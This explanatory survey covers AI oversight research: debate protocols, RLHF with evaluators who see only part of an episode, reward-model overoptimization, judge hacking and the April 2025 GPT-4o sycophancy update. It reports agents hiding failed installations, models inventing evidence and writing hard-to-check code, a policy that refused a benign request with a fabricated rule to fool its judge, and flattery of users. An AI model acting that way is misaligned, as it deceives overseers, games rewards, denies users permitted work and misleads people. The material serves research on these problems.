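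Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the correct answers. The proof starts them at even odds and adjusts them whenever a test available to Alice would reveal a difference from the correct answers. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. Each adjustment uses the correct answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would have to find it another way.

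### What the proof assumes

The first condition is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn the claim that most studies favor the drug, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

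In an ordinary chain of reasoning, every step has to hold, and ρ is as large as the number of steps. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, and the stakes are those of the example above. Bob gives her claim a 20% chance of being true and says there is an 80% chance that exactly one step is wrong, without indicating which. Each step then has a 99.2% chance of being correct. His figures are consistent, and at the end Alice can show that he is off by only 0.008. She earns 0.058 in total instead of 0.25, so Bob gains by lying. Setting ρ to 100 restores the guarantee but reduces an honest prover's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000.

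With *d* levels of splitting, training needs about ρᵈ debates before it produces a useful signal, compared with *q*ᵈ if Bob guesses among *q* subclaims. For twelve subclaims, five levels and ρ = 4, that is 1,024 debates instead of about 249,000. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. The protocol therefore avoids the most debates when there are many subclaims, which is also when the bound on Bob's computation is largest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing this computation as an open problem.

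The second condition is that Alice must know whether her own claim and every subclaim the debate might reach are true. Without this condition, stability would be easy to obtain. Irving noted in the discussion below his post with Brown-Cohen that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that there is always plenty of independent evidence. But an actual prover might have no idea whether the rewritten claims are true.

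Third, the debaters need similar abilities. In the last row of the table, Alice knows which subclaim is false and Bob doesn't, so she can pick a true subclaim, object that 2/3 is too low, and earn more than she would by being honest. Irving told a reader that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger prover could make arguments its opponent can't defend against. The theorem also assumes the human judge's answers are correct, so it doesn't cover systematic human error.

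### Stability from independent evidence

The 2025 version of the paper included a way to make arguments stable, based on the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The prover supports each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides, so doubt shrinks from one level of the argument to the next instead of growing. For example, if each of three independent pieces has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, while a chain that needs all three holds only 72.9% of the time.

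Three studies that use the same faulty dataset are not independent and may all be wrong together. The protocol can't detect this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that with this construction, safety depends on the evidence being independent, and somebody has to establish that by other means.

In July 2026 a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The new definition, used above, covers errors however they are correlated. Under it, if three pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable, their majority is guaranteed only 85% reliability. The revision also leaves out the construction from independent evidence. The paper still argues that stable arguments are plausible in fields such as empirical science and law, but it gives no general way of producing them.

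### Usefulness or safety

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may get very little reward for honesty, but lying won't get her much either. If Bob is well trained, her average reward will stay below a known threshold, from which developers could conclude that training had failed. If her arguments are stable and she knows the answers, she will answer nearly all questions correctly once neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. Both guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

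Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples where she had found the problem. She found the paper's title somewhat misleading and pointed out that its definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The 2026 definition no longer rules these arguments out entirely, but honest provers receive only tiny rewards for them.

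Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes replied that she had never claimed soundness was impossible, because a judge can achieve it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had originally raised was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones.

The protocol is better than ignoring long arguments, because it rewards stable, honest ones. But Barnes is right to doubt the larger claim of debate's proponents, who wanted judges to benefit from everything the debaters know. The protocol may leave out true answers that both debaters know but can support only with a fragile argument.

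Barnes would like a protocol that recognizes when the debaters could easily tell which branch of an argument contained a flaw, if there were one. Such a protocol would accept the honest proof in the RSA-2048 example, whose steps the debaters can quickly judge, and reject the dishonest argument about factors. Even this protocol would miss knowledge that can't be supported by an argument people can understand. Christiano gives the example that models may know how to translate a language they learned without seeing any translations, but have no short, stable argument for their translations.

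Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof relies on a certain other theorem. The judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

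### Theory since mid-2025

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. If the disputed computation has about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the operation Bob disputes and three to check it. But their model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscation.

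Other theorists have tried to do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method with a single AI works for every computation that relies on human judgment. Intuitively, if the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

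Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. An argument with 1,024 steps and a single flaw would not qualify. Suppose a computation can tolerate 1% wrong answers. If the AI reports a false result, more than 1% of the answers it gives must be false, and checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The actual protocols are more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers.

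In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduced the judge's work by restoring the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to what the judge has already asked. In their experiment, an image classifier stood in for human judgment. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries to check computations that made as many as 67 million queries. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. A related paper, *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), relies on a cryptographic assumption and also covers robust computations.

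These methods remove the need for a truthful opponent. But the AI still has to carry out the whole computation in steps that people could judge, so they don't help with knowledge that would take too much work to spell out, which recursion was meant to handle.

The 2025 impossibility result shows that some restriction like robustness is unavoidable for a single AI. Nobody has shown whether prover-estimator debate needs stability or whether a better protocol could do without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the important questions may fall into two groups. Some, like those in mathematics, depend on every step of an argument, and debaters could prove their answers in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof. Others rest on a lot of imperfect evidence and might have stable arguments.

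No theorem can show that real questions divide up this way, and one of the theorists' own examples doesn't fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate with the example of a legal contract, which Chen and colleagues used again in 2026. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgment can decide whether it is. The claim that such a contract is sound is therefore neither stable nor provable by a computer.

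## Proofs and user studies: rewarding AI when evaluators see only part of what happened

The theorems about debate assume that a human judge can answer one last, narrow question correctly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires more of people, because they judge whole answers or sequences of actions. Earlier analyses of RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything relevant to that judgment. When they don't, training can reward an AI for controlling what they see.

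In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes an early case in which evaluators were misled. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers noticed this and knew that the evaluators were having trouble judging depth, so they were able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene.

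### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when nobody makes such a correction. They started from a result about evaluators who see everything. Let the return G(s) be the total reward that an episode *s* deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator compares two episodes and prefers *s* to *s′* with probability

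σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β measures how consistent the evaluator is. If β is 1 and one episode is better by 2 points, the evaluator picks it 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, a learner can use these frequencies to work out the difference in return between any two episodes, and that is all it needs to find the best policy.

Lang and colleagues kept the noisy choices but let the evaluator see only observations, such as a log file, while the AI sees everything. The evaluator assigns a probability to each episode that could have produced the log, and judges the log by the probability-weighted average of those episodes' returns. A learner that doesn't allow for this treats the evaluator's estimate as the true return. If J(π) is the true average return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is the average return that evaluators would credit it with, then standard RLHF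 looks for the policy with the highest J_obs.

An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues defined two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and evaluators overrate it more.
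- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects an unfairly bad impression, but at a cost that isn't worth paying. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem assumes that a given episode always produces the same observations. If no policy both looks best and is truly best, the policy that RLHF selects shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy.

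The proof takes a few lines. No episode can look both better and worse than it is, so for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the selected policy must have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

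The theorem is nearly self-evident, since an inferior policy can win only if evaluators misjudge something in its favor. It doesn't show that an inferior policy will win, because that depends on what evaluators believe. "Deceptive" here doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive. The theorem's main contribution is showing that partial observation can also make an AI explain itself too much. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

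### Hiding a failed installation

In their main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way loses 1 more point, because the user dislikes it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

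If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried CUDA and hid the failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely estimates the return at −2. An openly reported failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return credited by evaluators |
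|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports any error | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | (11 − 5)/2 = 3 | (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides errors, although the user would be better off with the one that reports them.

A more suspicious evaluator would help here. If *r* is the extra penalty for a hidden failure, RLHF favors honest reporting once the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% in this example. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose that CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and that the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but to the evaluator it looks like 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator sees it that way. RLHF therefore selects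 an agent that overjustifies its behavior by attempting an installation that will probably fail, only because the attempt proves that it isn't hiding anything. If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

Lang and colleagues trained the agent with simulated evaluators, and its behavior changed exactly where these formulas predict. In a similar example with other software, the predictions failed in only four of the settings they tried.

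Evaluators can't always fix the problem by changing what they reward. For example, two actions might look identical except when the better one occasionally goes wrong. If evaluators reward the shared appearance, training favors the worse action because it produces that appearance every time. If they don't, training favors neither. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but then they could work out how good the policy was without watching the agent.

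### Modeling the evaluator's blind spots

In all of this the learner wrongly assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues also asked what a learner could find out if it knew exactly what evaluators see and what they conclude from it. Even with unlimited comparisons, it could narrow down the true return function G only to functions of the form

G + G′ + c,

where *c* is a constant and G′ is any return function that averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every possible log. Adding such a G′ changes none of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback can rule it out. Lang and colleagues call the set of these functions the ambiguity. It sometimes contains nothing but zero, and then the feedback determines the objective.

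The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and its true value is 10 points either way. An evaluator who considers the two cases equally likely would make the same choices if success were worth 20 points with suppression and 0 without it. Even a learner that modeled the evaluator correctly could settle on this second objective, and it would then train an agent to suppress errors.

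In the other example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install the package NumPy, whose installation reports only errors by default. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Here the feedback is sufficient because the learner can work out the value of stopping after Python from other episodes, which evaluators identify correctly. It can then subtract that value from the estimate for the ambiguous log to find the value of a quiet success.

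Lang and colleagues tested a learner of this kind on two versions of each example, all four chosen so that standard RLHF failed. The new learner found the best policy in three. One of these was the CUDA example with a low chance of success, where the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the learner's result there to luck.

To do this, the learner needs the probability that an evaluator assigns to every possible course of events after every possible log, and these probabilities differ from person to person. For a perfectly rational evaluator, they would depend on what that person expects AI systems to do. Real people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a computer, only about the few features they care about. The learner can't avoid needing these beliefs by inferring both people's values and their way of choosing from the same choices, unless it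 makes further assumptions. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs do only limited damage, but only for cases without ambiguity.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a weaker requirement: the learner's model only has to be broad enough to cover the evaluator's actual beliefs. Evaluators could also question the AI about what they can't see, but this runs into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where a similar worry arises differently, from the human simulator.

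### Language models that convince people of wrong answers

The theorem assumes unlimited data and evaluators who calculate averages without error, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training misleads ordinary people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

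For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the story and the model's argument for its choice. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgments.

The reading model was trained against two reward models. One imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other imitated judgments of arguments about these stories. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

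| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

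The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect that row. The evaluators hadn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On one problem, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize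 as wrong.

Other researchers dispute that this came from normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which left about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, so it could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

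Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with complete stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in their rerun of the original setup. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered.

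Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems cut texts short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check it. They still consider the deception unintended. Their measurements of human judgment stand, since the critics did not repeat that part of the study. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. About 30% of the programming problems were too long to fit, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

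The study is therefore good evidence that training against a poorly informed scorer can produce answers that fool people, but weak evidence about how often well-run RLHF does so. It also isn't a clean test of the theorem, because the theorem assumes an AI that sees everything and could choose to be honest, while the reading model usually lacked the information to give an honest answer.

### Long records of agents' actions

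Later studies looked at people overseeing agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or defective in a way that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects while being highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

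Giving people the agent's full record doesn't solve this. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had a list of the agent's steps with summaries and still missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old entries before updating a spreadsheet. Nobody who checked its work in a chat window found the error, compared with two of six people who saw the steps laid out as a workflow. That is too few people to show that the workflow helped.

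None of these three studies trained an agent on people's judgments, so they can't show that agents would learn to exploit such mistakes. They do show that evaluators can overlook something even when it is in the record. The theorem concerns what evaluators take in, and they may learn little more from a log of thousands of lines than from a short one.

Feedback can also fail when evaluators correctly judge everything they see. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a coding agent built a 3D scene of a house with trees and cars, while one person commented only on the finished picture. The agent failed all ten attempts at each of three levels of instruction. In one series, its code treated the ground as an obstacle, so it found no room for the trees and cars and left them out. When the evaluator said objects were missing, the agent stopped checking for collisions with the house, and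 objects overlapped. When told about the overlap, it went back to the original mistake. It succeeded in all three further tests after one instruction was added, to leave the ground out of the collision checks. The feedback had failed without any deception, because the picture didn't show which part of the code was wrong. The study covered only one task and one evaluator.

*RLHS* (2025) attributes misaligned behavior under RLHF to evaluators' uncertainty in general, including uncertainty about the future, and proposes collecting feedback after people have experienced the outcome. A user who tries to run CUDA, for example, will soon discover that it's missing, but delaying feedback can't help with a failure whose effects the user never notices.

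In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a second AI, the monitor, to read the agent's entire record and point out deception. They consider explicit models of evaluators' beliefs impractical for open-ended tasks, because someone would have to specify the possible beliefs by hand. A third system, the verifier, checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward for each confirmed accusation. They prove that the agent does better by being honest if the penalties outweigh what it gains by deceiving and the verifier's errors are small enough. In experiments on a shopping benchmark with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised the rate of tasks completed without deception by 39.8% over the best alternative. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

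This approach no longer depends on a person noticing the deception, but it assumes that the record contains the evidence and that the verifier, itself a language model, can recognize it. In the CUDA example, the monitor would see the instruction that discards error messages. The verifier would still have to decide whether the agent was hiding a failure or just keeping the log short.

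## Controlled measurement: optimizing against an imperfect reward model

Even evaluators who see everything and judge it correctly can review only a sample of a model's outputs, so a reward model has to score the rest. Developers test the reward model on comparisons left out of its training data, but these still involve ordinary outputs. Reward modeling works only if the scores are also accurate on the unusual outputs that training favors for their high scores.

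A reward model that is usually accurate can still mislead developers who optimize against it. Suppose it scores 99 answers in 100 correctly and greatly overrates the other one. The error hardly matters for an answer picked at random, but anyone who generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score will almost certainly keep an overrated one. Leike and colleagues had warned of reward gaming in 2018. But because human comparisons are expensive, nobody had carefully measured how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the outputs get worse.

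### A reward model in the role of the human

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labelers by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in their place and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores, whereas developers in real training see only the proxy score.

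They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization.

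### The two curves

To plot the scores, they needed a measure of how much they had optimized. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y* and the logarithm is natural. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. If a policy now always gives an answer that used to come up once in a hundred tries, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the model.

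Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R(d) = d(a − bd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The number *a* describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *b* how quickly errors in the proxy eat into the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. As an example, let *a* be 1 and *b* be 0.2 for best-of-n sampling:

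| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at *d* = 5. Generating ten answers brings most of the possible gain, and nobody would generate enough to lose it all. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, the second formula peaks at *d* ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* ≈ 7.4. The distances are not comparable between methods, though, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

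Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying various functional forms, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues thought the gold score fell mainly because the proxies became less accurate as the answers moved away from the proxies' training data. For example, among ordinary answers, longer ones might be better, and a proxy that had learned this would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

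### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies withstood more optimization, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict how high the gold score would peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues had thought that a larger policy might exploit a proxy faster, but their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is reassuring for overseeing stronger models, but it is based on only two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

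Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later proved that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward is true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². The original policy then produces an answer overrated by more than a million once in a trillion tries. If a new policy does so once in 100,000 tries, its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015, over a thousand times less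 than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The penalty barely increases, and the answers are no better than before.

With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, the trick doesn't work, because making extreme errors more common requires too much KL divergence. If the errors are also independent of quality, optimizing under a weak enough penalty can raise quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so the catastrophic case probably doesn't happen in current RLHF. But they doubted that real errors are independent of quality, and the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments suggest they were right.

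Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do without a reward model, such as direct preference optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two similar ones on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the gold judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fit about equally well, so the formula's exact form may not mean much.

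### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too high may get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

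Researchers at Google got less encouraging results with real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers optimized a policy against one reward model, the others often scored the policy's outputs differently, especially if they had started from a different pretrained model. Developers therefore can't use an ordinary accuracy test to identify which reward model will stay reliable under optimization.

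For summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, combining five reward models raised the win rate over the original policy from 85.3% to 90%, according to a larger reward model. But all five shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long because optimization greatly amplified a slight preference for long summaries in the human comparisons.

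A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows how much shared errors limit the benefit. If *J* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half.

### Judges that reason

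Developers now often use a language model as the judge. A reasoning model can think through an answer before grading it, which might make it harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an updated version of the gold-model experiment. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades, then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges.

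Training against judges that graded without reasoning led to the familiar overoptimization. Most policies eventually got close to the maximum grade from the judge they were trained against, while their grades from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. On a chart, this looks like a solution to overoptimization.

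The researchers then read more than 100 of the answers and found that the policy, trained from Llama 3.1, consistently used the same strategy. In one example, the user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that writing text was against platform policy. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The policy had therefore learned to fool the gold judge as well, so its high grades don't show whether it had become more useful.

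Liu and colleagues had already written rules against manipulation into the gold judge's instructions. They tried several more versions aimed at this trick, but it still worked. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with another model's. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from the other two models did much worse on the benchmark, and newer judges may be harder to manipulate. Still, Gao and colleagues had expected manipulation to require much more capable models than theirs, and here a model with 8 billion parameters learned to do it by trial and error.

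Only judges trained on the gold judge's written reasoning produced this result. Reasoning judges trained on its grades alone led to ordinary overoptimization. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning probably also reproduced its weaknesses, so outputs that fooled the trained judges also fooled the gold judge.

The study also provides strong evidence against judging a reward model by ordinary tests. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, and a larger judge that used written grading criteria instead of reasoning scored 89.7. Yet the gold judge gave policies higher grades as they trained against the reasoning judge and lower grades as they trained against the larger one.

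Math problems have an answer key, so checking solutions to them doesn't require a gold judge that policies can fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school problems, rewarding them when a language model judged the solution correct without seeing the key. The models hacked every judge to some degree, meaning they won its approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

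| Judge of the smaller model | Share of answers accepted, before and after | Share of answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (OLMo 2) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Unlike in the earlier studies, the models hardly improved before they declined. None of the twelve pairings of model and judge gained more than 4 percentage points on average at any time. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points. The smaller one didn't improve detectably even then, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress, though they do seem to have caused its decline.

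Within a model family, larger judges were fooled less, so choosing a better judge helps. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict which known weaknesses a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

A gold judge is still useful because a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises shows that something is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't cause this, since it would only shift that judge's whole curve up or down. But scores that rise together don't rule out a problem, because a policy can fool both judges, as the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b show.

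### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

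A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. The company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It also made other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

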